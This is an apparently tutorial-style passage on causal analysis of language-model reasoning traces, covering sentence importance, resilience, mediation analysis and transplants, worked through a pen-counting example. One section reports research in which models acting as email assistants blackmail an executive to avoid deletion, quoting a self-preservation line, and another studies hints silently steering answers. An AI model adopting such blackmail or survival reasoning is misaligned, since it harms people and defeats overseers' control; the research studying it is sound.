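The test so far assumes that someone has already found the error. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead measured the influence of every sentence in a trace, whether or not the sentence was correct. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, on 10 competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences each.

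At each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something in its place. They then discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original. The importance of a sentence *S* is

importance(*S*) = D_KL[ *p*(answer | replacement differs from *S*) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*) ].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the two sets of continuations give the same answers equally often, and grows as their answer frequencies diverge.

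Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model reversed an earlier idea, had the highest average importance. Calculations and recalled facts had less. A second small model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern.

In one trace, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was initially heading for 20, because each of the five digits takes four binary digits, but the first digit's binary form starts with a zero that isn't counted, so the answer is 19. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when it decided to convert the number to decimal first. Earlier researchers often cut a trace off and made the model answer at once. That method doesn't detect the rise at sentence 13, because the model has not yet done the conversion it needs to get the right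 answer. It ranks calculations as the most important sentences.

The low average for calculations doesn't show that arithmetic errors are mostly inert, because most of these calculations were probably correct, and at most points the model would have written the same one again. The filter on meaning compares embeddings, so it may also treat "3 × 4 = 12" as equivalent to "3 × 4 = 14" and discard the replacement that corrects the error. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about 10 replacements survive the filter.

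Importance also differs from the total effect because it has no direction. Its formula measures any change in the answers, even though the researchers introduce it as the extent to which a sentence makes the answer incorrect. In the trace that has already ruled out selling the loose pens, correcting 14 to 12 moves the answer from $28 to $24. The error therefore has high importance, but its total effect is zero because both answers are wrong. To find load-bearing errors, an experimenter should compare rates of wrong answers and use importance only to decide where to look.

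### Ideas that return after removal

A model may write a removed idea again a few lines later. After the correction to 12, for example, it might recalculate the boxed pens, get 14 and finish at $40. If it does this most of the time, the total effect of the original error is small, so the error is inert by definition, even though the 14 did harm.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this tendency and call it resilience. They resample from a sentence onward and search the new text for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that place, and repeat until the idea no longer appears. The number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience. They also calculate a second importance score using only continuations in which the idea never comes back.

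Their main test case was a scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant and learns from the inbox that an executive is having an affair and is about to delete the model. The researchers took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four models. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any category. They also scored almost zero on the second importance score, at 0.001 to 0.003, while planning sentences scored higher. The ordinary importance score had differed little between categories.

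The second score has a weakness, however, because it depends on selecting continuations by what happens later in them. A continuation in which no plan to blackmail ever reappears will rarely end in blackmail, whatever effect the original planning sentence had. Part of the high score for planning may come from this selection. The near-zero score for self-preservation is more convincing, since the same selection could have inflated it too.

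After correcting an error, the experimenter should search the continuations for the old value and, if 14 keeps reappearing, report that alongside the small total effect.

### Does it matter who writes the replacement?

Macar and colleagues also tested whether replacements work better when they are on-policy. They inserted sentences that might deter the model from blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from a different trace by the same model. The on-policy sentences were ones the model itself had written at that exact point, which happened to express the intended meaning.

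The first three types of insertion changed the rate of blackmail very little. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 11% of the on-policy insertions, compared with 25% to 28% of the others. In a similar scenario about whistleblowing, it did so after 7% of the on-policy insertions and 14% to 26% of the others.

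The comparison was much less clear on mathematics problems. The model ignored 32% of the on-policy sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones, and handwritten sentences changed its plan 65% of the time, compared with 55% for on-policy ones. On-policy sentences still had a slightly larger local effect on an overall scale from 0 to 5, scoring 3.84 against 3.49. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a strategic one does.

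A correction that the experimenter types, such as "3 × 4 = 12", has exactly the same effect as one the model wrote itself if every token matches, because the model works only from the text. The effect does depend on whether the sentence fits the surrounding text. An experimenter can check the fit by sampling the step 100 times from just before the error. If the correction appears among the samples, it is on-policy, because the model generated it. If it never appears, the total effect describes a situation that the model would seldom get into by itself.

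### The point of commitment

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* describes a tool for analyzing failures by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. For each step of a failed run, Shah's tool has the agent decide again and continue to the end. If the failure rate drops, the original step may have been at fault, but the drop could also come from the later steps, which are new as well.

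In the pen example, suppose the model gets 3 × 4 right half the time. Redrawing the line "3 × 4 = 14" fixes about half of the runs. Redrawing the harmless sentence before it, "The shop packs 3 boxes", also fixes about half, because the model has to write the multiplication again. Both lines show the same effect, although only one contains an error. The basic test at the start of this section avoids this problem by inserting the error and the correction at the same place and redrawing only what follows.

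Shah solves this by picking the *latest* step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the point of commitment, the last step at which deciding again could still have saved the run. The rule correctly identified the middle step as the cause of failure in a synthetic three-step process. Shah also offers Shapley values for failures that several steps cause together.

The rule's result depends on the number of runs, a flaw that the synthetic test did not expose. Suppose the rescue rates in the pen example are 50% for the first two lines, 10% for "14 + 6 = 20", where the model occasionally notices the slip, and 1% for the last line. Shah computes a bootstrap interval by repeatedly redrawing from the observed results at random. This interval excludes zero once about four runs have been rescued. The table shows the expected number of rescued runs.

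| Line redrawn | 20 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The shop packs 3 boxes" | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| "3 × 4 = 14" | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| "14 + 6 = 20" | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| "20 × $2 = $40" | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| Line the rule usually picks | "3 × 4 = 14" | "14 + 6 = 20" | "20 × $2 = $40" |

The rule locates the error with 20 runs but places it too late with 100, because adding runs moves the estimate towards the end of the trace instead of stabilizing it. Knowing the rescue rates exactly would not fix this, since the last step from which the model can recover may not be the step where the trace went wrong.

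Setting a minimum effect size removes the dependence on sample size. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) identifies the first step from which the success rate stays at or below 10% for the rest of the recorded trace. More continuations make that step easier to locate but don't change which step it is. In failed traces by two small Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems, the median position of that step was 70% and 75% of the way through.

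Their estimates are noisy because each rests on only 4 to 16 continuations. If the true success rate at some point is 15%, eight continuations will all fail 27% of the time, making success from that point look impossible. The researchers collected two separate sets of continuations and classified some of the same traces differently depending on which set they used. They also found that more than half of the failed traces had no such step or any other turning point, because the success rate never rose above 10%, even from the bare question.

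Other papers define commitment differently. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) stops a trace after each step and has the model answer immediately. It finds that the probability of the final answer typically jumps after one pivotal step and then hardly moves, even while the model keeps hedging and rechecking. This locates the step where the model can already give its final answer, which may come well after that answer became the likely outcome, as in the binary-digits example. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) looks for the earliest wrong assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that substantially restricts the later reasoning. It treats minor arithmetic slips separately, so it would probably miss "3 × 4 = 14", even though that slip has a total effect of 0.50.

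### A cheaper estimate from log probabilities

This resampling takes a lot of compute. An average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations for each requires 14,400 in total. Macar and colleagues name the compute required as the main limitation of their approach. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) propose AttriCoT, which generates no new text.

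AttriCoT divides the question and the trace into units, such as sentences, and removes them one at a time. After each removal, the model reads through what remains and calculates how probable it finds every later unit, exactly as originally written. The method works with the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the unit's tokens. It then fits a linear model,

log probability of unit *t* ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the earlier units still present,

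in which each weight shows how strongly one unit supports another. A trace with 144 sentences and a question of 6 sentences needs about 150 such readings, and a reading is much cheaper than a continuation.

To evaluate AttriCoT, the researchers removed the units it ranked as most important for a later unit and measured how far that unit's log probability fell. The closest competitor was another technique from *Thought Anchors*, which stops the model from attending to one sentence and records how its predictions for later sentences change. On school word problems, AttriCoT scored between 3% and 19% higher than the better of two versions of that technique, depending on the model. Asking a language model to rank the units did much worse. The comparison somewhat favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT itself measures the drop in log probability after removing units.

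AttriCoT does not measure the rate of wrong answers. In the pen example, removing "3 × 4 = 14" would make "14 + 6 = 20" much less probable, because nothing before it would mention 14. But the removal would hardly affect "20 × $2 = $40", since the 20 is still there. AttriCoT would correctly link each line to the next and could still give the error almost no weight for the final answer. Only a new continuation shows that the model would have continued from 12 to 18, and then to $36.

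Repetition causes a similar problem. If the trace states the 14 twice, removing either statement alone changes little, so both can look unimportant. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model and the removal of single units are limitations. They also tested removing some units in pairs, which improved the results slightly.

AttriCoT can therefore help an experimenter choose which of many suspect steps to rerun first. Steps with low weights can still be worth rerunning, because the originating error in the pen example could have a low weight.

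## Splitting the error's effect with mediation analysis

In the pen example, correcting "3 × 4 = 14" lowered the rate of wrong answers from 80% to 30%, a total effect of 0.50. That makes the error load-bearing but does not show how it leads to wrong answers. The model may write "14 + 6 = 20" on the next line and work from the 20, in which case the later text carries the error forward. Or it may write "now add the loose pens and multiply by the price", which contains no wrong number, and take the 14 directly from the wrong step when it works out the answer.

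The route matters for repairs. Changing the 14 to 12 in a finished trace should be enough if the later text contains no number, but may not help if it already contains the wrong total. A wrong number is also easier for a reader to follow when it keeps reappearing in the trace than when the model uses it without restating it.

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a total effect is indirect, meaning that it runs through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and how much is direct. Here the mediator is the later text.

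### Definitions from medicine

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, consider a trial that randomly assigns people to smoke or to stop, and counts heart attacks. They ask whether smoking causes heart attacks by any route other than high blood pressure. The trial measures the total effect of smoking, but by itself it doesn't separate out the effect of those other routes. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, can't separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. They also showed that the most common method, adjusting statistically for the mediator (here, blood pressure), can give a biased answer.

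Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, gave general definitions that researchers still use. For a reasoning trace, let *X* be the step, with *X* = 1 for the wrong version and *X* = 0 for the corrected one. Let *M* be the later text, and let *Y* be 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The definitions use two potential outcomes, which are values that a variable would take if an experimenter set the others:

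- *M*(*x*) is the later text the model would write after version *x* of the step.
- *Y*(*x*, *m*) is the outcome if the step is *x* and the later text is *m*.

Writing E for the average over many runs, which here is just the rate of wrong answers, the three effects are

controlled direct effect at *m* = E[*Y*(1, *m*)] − E[*Y*(0, *m*)]

natural direct effect = E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))]

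natural indirect effect = E[*Y*(0, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))].

To measure the controlled direct effect, the experimenter picks one later text and puts it after both versions of the step. The effect depends on which text is used. After "now add the loose pens and multiply by the price", the model would answer $36 if the step contains 12 and $40 if it contains 14, so the effect is 1. After "12 + 6 = 18", the model would probably answer $36 either way, so the effect would probably be 0.

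The natural direct effect is the effect of changing only the step, while keeping the later text that the model would have written after the corrected step. The natural indirect effect is the effect of keeping the corrected step but swapping in the later text that the model would have written after the wrong one.

Pearl shows that the controlled and natural direct effects can differ. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and the drug works only when taken with aspirin. Without the drug, the patient takes no aspirin, and adding the drug alone does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor makes the patient take aspirin with or without the drug, the drug helps, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

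The indirect effect has a natural version but no controlled one. Holding the later text fixed blocks the indirect effect and leaves the direct effect, but Pearl points out that no variable can be held fixed to do the reverse. Other papers use different names for the same quantities. Robins and Richardson note that the natural direct effect is what Robins and Greenland had earlier defined as the "pure" direct effect.

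The natural effects combine the outcome under one version of the cause with the mediator from the other. In *Evaluating Causal Indirect Effects When Mediators Are Left-Censored*, a study of how COVID-19 antibody treatments work, Jiang, Hughes and Hejazi (2026) call this a cross-world counterfactual because it would require two incompatible interventions. Nobody can give a patient the antibodies along with the virus level the patient would have had without them. With a language model, an experimenter can create this combination by cutting the later text out of one run and pasting it into another.

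### The four combinations

Pasting text in this way and reading off the answer is a transplant. For the pen example, the experiment has four steps.

1. Keep the question and the earlier text, add "3 × 4 = 12", and have the model write 100 continuations. Cut each one just before it gives an amount in dollars.
2. Do the same after "3 × 4 = 14".
3. Put each of the 200 later texts after the corrected step and have the model give its answer at once. Then put each of them after the wrong step and do the same.
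4. Count the wrong answers in each combination.

The table shows invented counts out of 100.

| | Later text written after 12 | Later text written after 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Step says 12 | 30 | 70 |
| Step says 14 | 35 | 80 |

The 30 and the 80 come from steps with their own later text, and the other two counts come from transplants. Replacing 12 with 14 above the text written after 12 raises the count from 30 to 35, so the natural direct effect is 0.05. Keeping the 14 and switching to the text written after it raises the count from 35 to 80, a further 0.45. Together they make up the total effect:

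0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50.

Most of the error's effect therefore comes through the later text. If a developer only changes the 14 to 12 in the finished traces, wrong answers fall from 80 to 70. If the developer instead keeps the 14 and replaces everything after it with text written after 12, wrong answers fall to 35.

The 30 and the 80 should match the rates from ordinary continuations. If they don't, cutting the text and demanding an immediate answer has changed the model's behaviour, and the other two counts are suspect too.

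Reading the later texts can show where the four counts come from. Suppose they fall into three kinds.

| Later text | Written after 12 | Written after 14 | Answer if step says 12 | Answer if step says 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right total, 18 pens | 65 | 20 | Right | Right |
| Gives no total | 5 | 10 | Right | Wrong |
| Gives a wrong total, such as 12 or 20 pens | 30 | 70 | Wrong | Wrong |

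The controlled direct effect is 1 for texts that give no total and 0 for the others. As Pearl shows for simple cases like this one, the natural direct effect is the average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each later text follows the corrected step. Here it is 0.65 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.05.

Using the same 100 texts after both versions of the step also makes the estimate of the direct effect much more precise. Because 95 of the 100 pairs of answers agree, the 95% interval around 0.05 is about ±0.04, compared with about ±0.13 for separate sets of texts. The narrower interval is only a rough guide, since it is based on the five pairs that disagree.

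Strictly, *M*(0) is the later text that one particular run would have contained, while the transplant uses texts drawn at random from those the model might write. In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012, first published 2006) defined natural effects in this second way, without counterfactuals. Robins and Richardson object that this gives a different quantity the same name. The two quantities are equal only under certain assumptions about the randomness.

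### Why the order matters

The calculation above changed the step first and the later text second. Changing the later text first gives a different split. With the step at 12, switching to the text written after 14 raises the count from 30 to 70, so the natural indirect effect is 0.40. Changing the step to 14 then raises it from 70 to 80, which adds 0.10:

0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50.

Depending on the order, 90% or 80% of the total effect is indirect. To distinguish the versions, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the effects measured from the starting point of 30 "pure" and those that end at 80 "total".

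| Order of changes | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step first | 0.05 (pure) | 0.45 (total) |
| Later text first | 0.10 (total) | 0.40 (pure) |

Pearl's two natural effects are both the pure kind. They add up to 0.45, which is 0.05 less than the total effect. The missing 0.05 is an interaction: the wrong step and its later text cause more wrong answers together than the sum of what each causes alone. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formula for this mediated interaction, which uses all four counts:

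80 − 70 − 35 + 30 = 5 points.

In the three-way breakdown of later texts, the interaction arises because the model uses the earlier 14 only when the later text gives no total, and such texts are twice as common after the wrong step. But the same four counts could also come from a model that recalculates when steps contradict each other. It may recalculate when "14 + 6 = 20" follows "3 × 4 = 12", but after "3 × 4 = 14" there is no contradiction to prompt this. We would have to read the texts and answers to tell which happened.

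The interaction can be far larger than this. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates a protein and then acts with it against the disease. Neither the drug nor the active protein has any effect on the disease alone, so both pure effects are zero even though the treatment works.

A careful model could behave in the same way. If it recovers from the error whenever the step and the later text disagree, the counts might be 30, 30, 30 and 80. Changing the step first would make the whole 0.50 indirect, and changing the later text first would make it all direct. Neither label fits, because the error led to extra wrong answers only when nothing in the trace contradicted the 14.

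The two effects can also have opposite signs. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing blood clots directly, but it also reduces them indirectly by preventing pregnancies, which encourage clots. An obvious error in a trace might likewise make the model recheck all its work and include the loose pens. Suppose the corrected step gives 30 wrong answers out of 100 with its own text and 15 with the more careful text that follows the wrong step, while the wrong step gives 45 with the corrected step's text and 30 with its own. The direct effect is then +0.15, the indirect effect is −0.15 and the total effect is zero. The error is inert by definition, even though it affects the answer by both routes.

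An experimenter should therefore report all four counts, because a single "percentage mediated" doesn't show the order, the interaction or any cancellation. Detecting a small interaction also takes many runs. With 100 texts from each version of the step, the interval around the 5-point interaction is about ±7 points, so the two splits in the pen example might differ only by chance. About 400 texts from each version would be enough to rule out an interaction of zero.

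### Where the later text ends

The split also depends on where the experimenter cuts off the later text. The counts above come from texts that stop before the dollar amount. If the texts include "20 × $2 = $40", the model only has to repeat the $40 as its final answer, regardless of the earlier step. The table is based on the assumption that it always does this.

| Where the later text ends | 12, own text | 14, text from 12 | 12, text from 14 | 14, own text | Direct effect (step first) | Indirect effect (step first) |
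|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the step | 30 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Before the amount in dollars | 30 | 35 | 70 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| After the amount in dollars | 30 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0.50 |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the direct effect falls from 0.50 to zero. In the last row it disappears almost by construction, because the later text already contains the $40. The model may have looked back at the 14 to work out the $40, but that now counts as part of the indirect route. So if the transplanted text already states the conclusion, a direct effect close to zero is weak evidence that the model ignored the wrong step.

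In the first row there is no later text to transplant. The model has to write all its working again, so the whole effect counts as direct. A later cut can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the model writes two more lines of working after the transplanted text, any effect of the 14 that passes through those lines counts as direct. The procedure therefore has the model answer immediately after the transplanted text.

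Removing only the last line of a long trace may not be enough, because models often state an answer early and then spend many lines rechecking it. The cut has to come before the model first states its answer, and the experimenter should report where it was. Testing two or three cuts shows how much the result depends on where the trace is cut.

Another option is to treat the working and the stated amount as two mediators, one after the other. Kundu, Chen and Song (2026), in *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways*, define effects for chains of this kind. In their main example, exposure to a toxic substance before birth may affect birth weight, then a marker in the blood during adolescence, and finally body mass index. With two mediators there are four paths from cause to outcome:

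- From the error straight to the answer.
- Through the working only.
- Through the stated amount only.
- Through the working and then the stated amount.

If the final answer always repeats the stated amount, the first two paths contribute nothing. The path through the working and then the amount contributes 0.40, since that is the effect of the later text when the step says 12. The path through the amount alone contributes the remaining 0.10, which comes from runs where the model looked back at the 14 to calculate the dollars. This split keeps the information that the last row of the table loses. Only the definitions from Kundu and colleagues apply here, because their estimation method is for mediators measured on a continuous scale.

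### Earlier studies with the question as the cause

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied mediation analysis to twelve language models. To their knowledge, this was the first use of the method to study how faithfully models reason. They treated the question as the cause and the entire chain of thought as the mediator.

The researchers had GPT-4 alter each question and removed poor alterations by hand. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune. The model then wrote a chain of thought for each version. To measure the indirect effect, they gave the model the original question with the chain for the altered one and recorded how far its accuracy fell. To measure the direct effect, they kept the original chain and changed the question. These are Pearl's natural effects, except for the sign and the use of accuracy instead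 of wrong answers. The table gives them in percentage points.

| Task | ChatGPT: indirect | ChatGPT: direct | GPT-4: indirect | GPT-4: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

ChatGPT's answers to word problems depended almost entirely on the chain. GPT-4's depended on it much less. When Paul and colleagues read the outputs, they found that GPT-4 had treated the transplanted steps as mistakes and then written correct ones. They take a low indirect effect as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but it can also reflect sound checking, since a model asked about Vulcan has good reason to reject an argument about Neptune.

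The indirect effect was smaller on longer problems. For ChatGPT it fell from 65.6 points on two-step word problems to 25 on seven-step ones, and for Llama-3-70B it fell from 66.9 to 0. The researchers conclude that the models reason less faithfully as chains get longer. Part of the fall could instead come from lower initial accuracy, because a model that solves few of the seven-step problems with its own chain can't lose much accuracy.

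Smaller models could not write plausible chains, so Paul and colleagues gave them chains written by GPT-4 and called the effect they measured a "controlled indirect effect". Pearl defines no such effect. Measuring an indirect effect requires the chain that the tested model would itself have written for the altered question. The experiment keeps the question fixed and compares two GPT-4 chains, so it measures the chain's effect on the answer but omits the question's effect on the chain. It shows how readily a model follows another model's reasoning, which is useful to know but is not an indirect effect.

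The researchers tested ChatGPT in both ways, and the source of the chains mattered on some tasks. On word problems the figures were close, at 56.3 points with ChatGPT's own chains and 57.8 with GPT-4's. But they were 15.3 and 2.6 on the yes-or-no questions, and 21.1 and 4.6 on causal understanding. The figures for the smaller models may therefore be poor guides to how those models use their own reasoning.

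Bao and colleagues, whose random-digit test appeared earlier, also kept GPT-3.5's trace fixed and changed the instruction, either by rewording it or by adding a suggestion that a wrong answer was correct. This measures the natural direct effect, because the model had written the trace under the original instruction. They then repeated the test with a correct worked solution in place of the model's trace, which measures the controlled direct effect. The table shows accuracy when the instruction suggested a wrong answer.

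| Task | Own trace, original instruction | Own trace, wrong suggestion | Correct solution, original instruction | Correct solution, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.2% | 22.8% | 76.8% | 19.8% |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 41.2% | 64.2% | 48.8% |
| School word problems | 74.2% | 74.6% | 100% | 100% |

On addition, the suggestion often overrode the trace, even when the trace was a correct solution. On word problems, it had practically no effect. On multiplication, the choice of mediator mattered. The direct effect was about 4 points with the model's own trace, which was not statistically significant, and a significant 15 points or so with the correct solution. One likely reason is that the model's own traces already led to wrong answers more than half the time, so the suggestion had fewer right answers to change.

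Both studies are from 2024, and they describe how models behave on whole tasks without classifying individual errors. An indirect effect of 56 points means that ChatGPT's answers usually changed when the whole chain did, but the chain might still contain several false statements that made no difference. A small indirect effect would not prove that every error was inert either, because replacing a whole chain can cause a model to start again, while changing one number would not.

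### How a hint spreads through a trace

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues transplanted reasoning sentence by sentence. The cause they studied was a hint in the question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B each question from a set drawn from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. On 40 questions, the hint raised the share of answers that matched it by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

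They then removed the hint from the question, kept only the first sentence of the trace, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Since the hint was gone, it could influence the new answers only through the sentences it had already helped to produce. In the notation above, the step is set to 0 and the later text comes from *M*(1), so the experiment measures an indirect effect through a growing part of the text.

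The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the researchers added sentences. The model without the hint did not immediately reject the biased reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly changes many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, was 30% less common in traces written with the hint.

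The researchers chose problems on which the hint worked and traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the height of the curves is weak evidence about hints in general. A trace picked at random would probably have less influence. The curves must also rise towards the end, where the trace contains the conclusion and the model only has to repeat it, so the rise through the middle of the traces is better evidence of gradual influence. The main experiment only moves text from the question with the hint to the question without it. Measuring a direct effect would require putting text written without the hint after a question that includes it.

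The same procedure can show where an error enters the later text. In the pen example, the experimenter would add the text written after 14 below the corrected step, one sentence at a time. The failure rate should stay near 30% until "14 + 6 = 20" is added, and then jump. A mistaken assumption at the start of a long proof might behave more like the hint, because it could influence many later choices without being repeated in any of them. In that case, no single later sentence would account for the failure, and searching the trace for a repeated wrong value would not reveal the error's effect.

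Macar and colleagues also used kinds of sentence as mediators when studying how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They compared decisions on the same CV under names typical of Black women and of White men, and recorded which of 16 kinds of sentence appeared in each trace. Across eight versions of the task, these sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' total effect, and the mediation was statistically significant in five. For this estimate, the researchers fitted a regression to traces as the model wrote them, without inserting or removing sentences, so something else in the trace could have produced both a sentence and the decision that followed it.

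## The assumptions that make the split valid

Macar and colleagues' regression and the transplants in the pen example both split a total effect into direct and indirect parts, but only the transplants use texts an experimenter assembled. Whether either split is valid depends on identification, meaning whether the available data or experiments can determine the effects, and under what assumptions.

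Most of the difficulty comes from one quantity, E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))], the rate of wrong answers if the step contains 14 but the later text is what the model would have written after 12. The natural direct effect depends on this quantity, but it can't be observed in an ordinary run. In the pen example, the transplants gave an estimate of 35 out of 100.

### The assumptions in symbols and in words

Let *C* be everything in place before the step: the question, the earlier text, any instructions and the sampling settings. The sign ⟂ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

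Consistency requires that

*M* = *M*(*x*) if *X* = *x*, and *Y* = *Y*(*x*, *m*) if *X* = *x* and *M* = *m*.

The split assumes that setting a step to 12 has the same results as the model writing 12 itself. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) adds a third part for combinations such as the transplant: *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) = *Y*(*x*, *m*) if *M*(*x*′) = *m*. The answer may depend on which later text is present, but not on how it got there. This can fail with patients, because people may react differently to something a doctor imposes than to the same thing arising by itself. With a language model, identical tokens have identical effects whoever wrote them. The assumption fails if the interface changes those tokens, for example by accepting an edited trace only as part of the user's message, so that the model reads it as someone else's work.

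Positivity requires that

P(*X* = *x* | *C*) > 0 and P(*M* = *m* | *X* = *x*, *C*) > 0

for both versions of the step and every later text *m* in the calculation. Nobody can learn from records what happens in a combination that never occurs. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, distinguish structural violations, where the combination is impossible, from chance ones, where it happens to be missing from the sample. An experimenter who types both the step and the later text can create any combination. One who only redraws the step can't. As Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out, redrawing a step that always comes out the same, the extreme case of a habitual error, gives an effect of exactly zero, however much the step matters.

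Three assumptions rule out confounding, which means a common cause that creates a misleading association:

*X* ⟂ *Y*(*x*, *m*) | *C*

*X* ⟂ *M*(*x*) | *C*

*M* ⟂ *Y*(*x*, *m*) | *X*, *C*.

Apart from what *C* records, nothing may influence both the step and the answer, both the step and the later text, or both the later text and the answer. Assigning the step at random, or typing it in, rules out the first two kinds of influence but not the third. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) discusses an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The experimenters randomised which version each student saw, but the proposed mediator was the students' own concern for public order. A student's politics could influence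 both that concern and tolerance of the rally.

Cross-world independence requires that

*Y*(*x*, *m*) ⟂ *M*(*x*′) | *C*, even when *x* and *x*′ differ.

Once *C* is known, the later text that a run would contain after 12 must be independent of how that run would answer after 14 with a given text. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show how this can fail even when the other assumptions hold. In their example, knee surgery may improve quality of life by letting people walk faster. A hypothetical gene slows walking only in people who have not had surgery, and worsens scarring only in people who have. Walking speed without surgery and quality of life after surgery therefore both depend on the gene. But the gene does not affect walking speed in patients who had surgery, and it does not affect scarring in the others,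 so neither group shows any confounding.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), no physical experiment can guarantee cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez, following Robins and Greenland, say that checking it would require a crossover trial without carryover, in which each patient returns completely to the starting state between treatments. This is rarely possible with people, but we can reset a language model just by deleting the text after the step and starting again.

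The last requirement is that the error must not affect a confounder of the mediator and the answer. If the error changes a variable *L* that influences both the mediator and the answer, the natural effects are generally not identified, even if the experimenter records *L* perfectly. Transplanting the full later text avoids this problem because the mediator then includes everything the model writes between the error and the answer. With a smaller mediator, such confounding becomes the main obstacle.

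### Why transplants give the right averages

Suppose the experimenter sets the text, the record contains the whole context, and the model uses fresh random numbers for every token. The later text and the outcome then have the form

*M*(*x*) = *f*(*C*, *x*, *U*_M)

*Y*(*x*, *m*) = *g*(*C*, *x*, *m*, *U*_Y),

where *U*_M stands for the random numbers used in writing the later text and *U*_Y for those used in writing the answer. Because the numbers are fresh, *U*_M ⟂ *U*_Y. It follows that

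E[*Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) | *C*]

= Σ_m P(*M*(*x*′) = *m* | *C*) × E[*Y*(*x*, *m*) | *M*(*x*′) = *m*, *C*]

= Σ_m P(*M*(*x*′) = *m* | *C*) × E[*Y*(*x*, *m*) | *C*]

= Σ_m P(*m* | *x*′, *C*) × P(wrong answer | *x*, *m*, *C*).

The first equality sorts the runs by their later text. The second drops the condition on *M*(*x*′), because *M*(*x*′) varies only with *U*_M and *Y*(*x*, *m*) only with *U*_Y. The third uses consistency to replace the potential outcomes with rates that an experiment can measure.

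Putting these rates into the definitions of the two effects gives the mediation formula, here with *C* left out for brevity:

natural direct effect = Σ_m [P(wrong | 1, *m*) − P(wrong | 0, *m*)] × P(*m* | 0)

natural indirect effect = Σ_m P(wrong | 0, *m*) × [P(*m* | 1) − P(*m* | 0)].

Pearl proved that the formula holds in any causal model without feedback loops in which each variable has its own independent noise. In ordinary sampling from a language model, the software makes the noise independent, whereas medical researchers have to assume that it is.

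Summing over every possible later text is infeasible, but transplants estimate the sum by sampling. Texts written after 12 are sampled in proportion to their probability, so the plain average of the answers approaches the sum. In the pen example, that average is 35 wrong answers out of 100.

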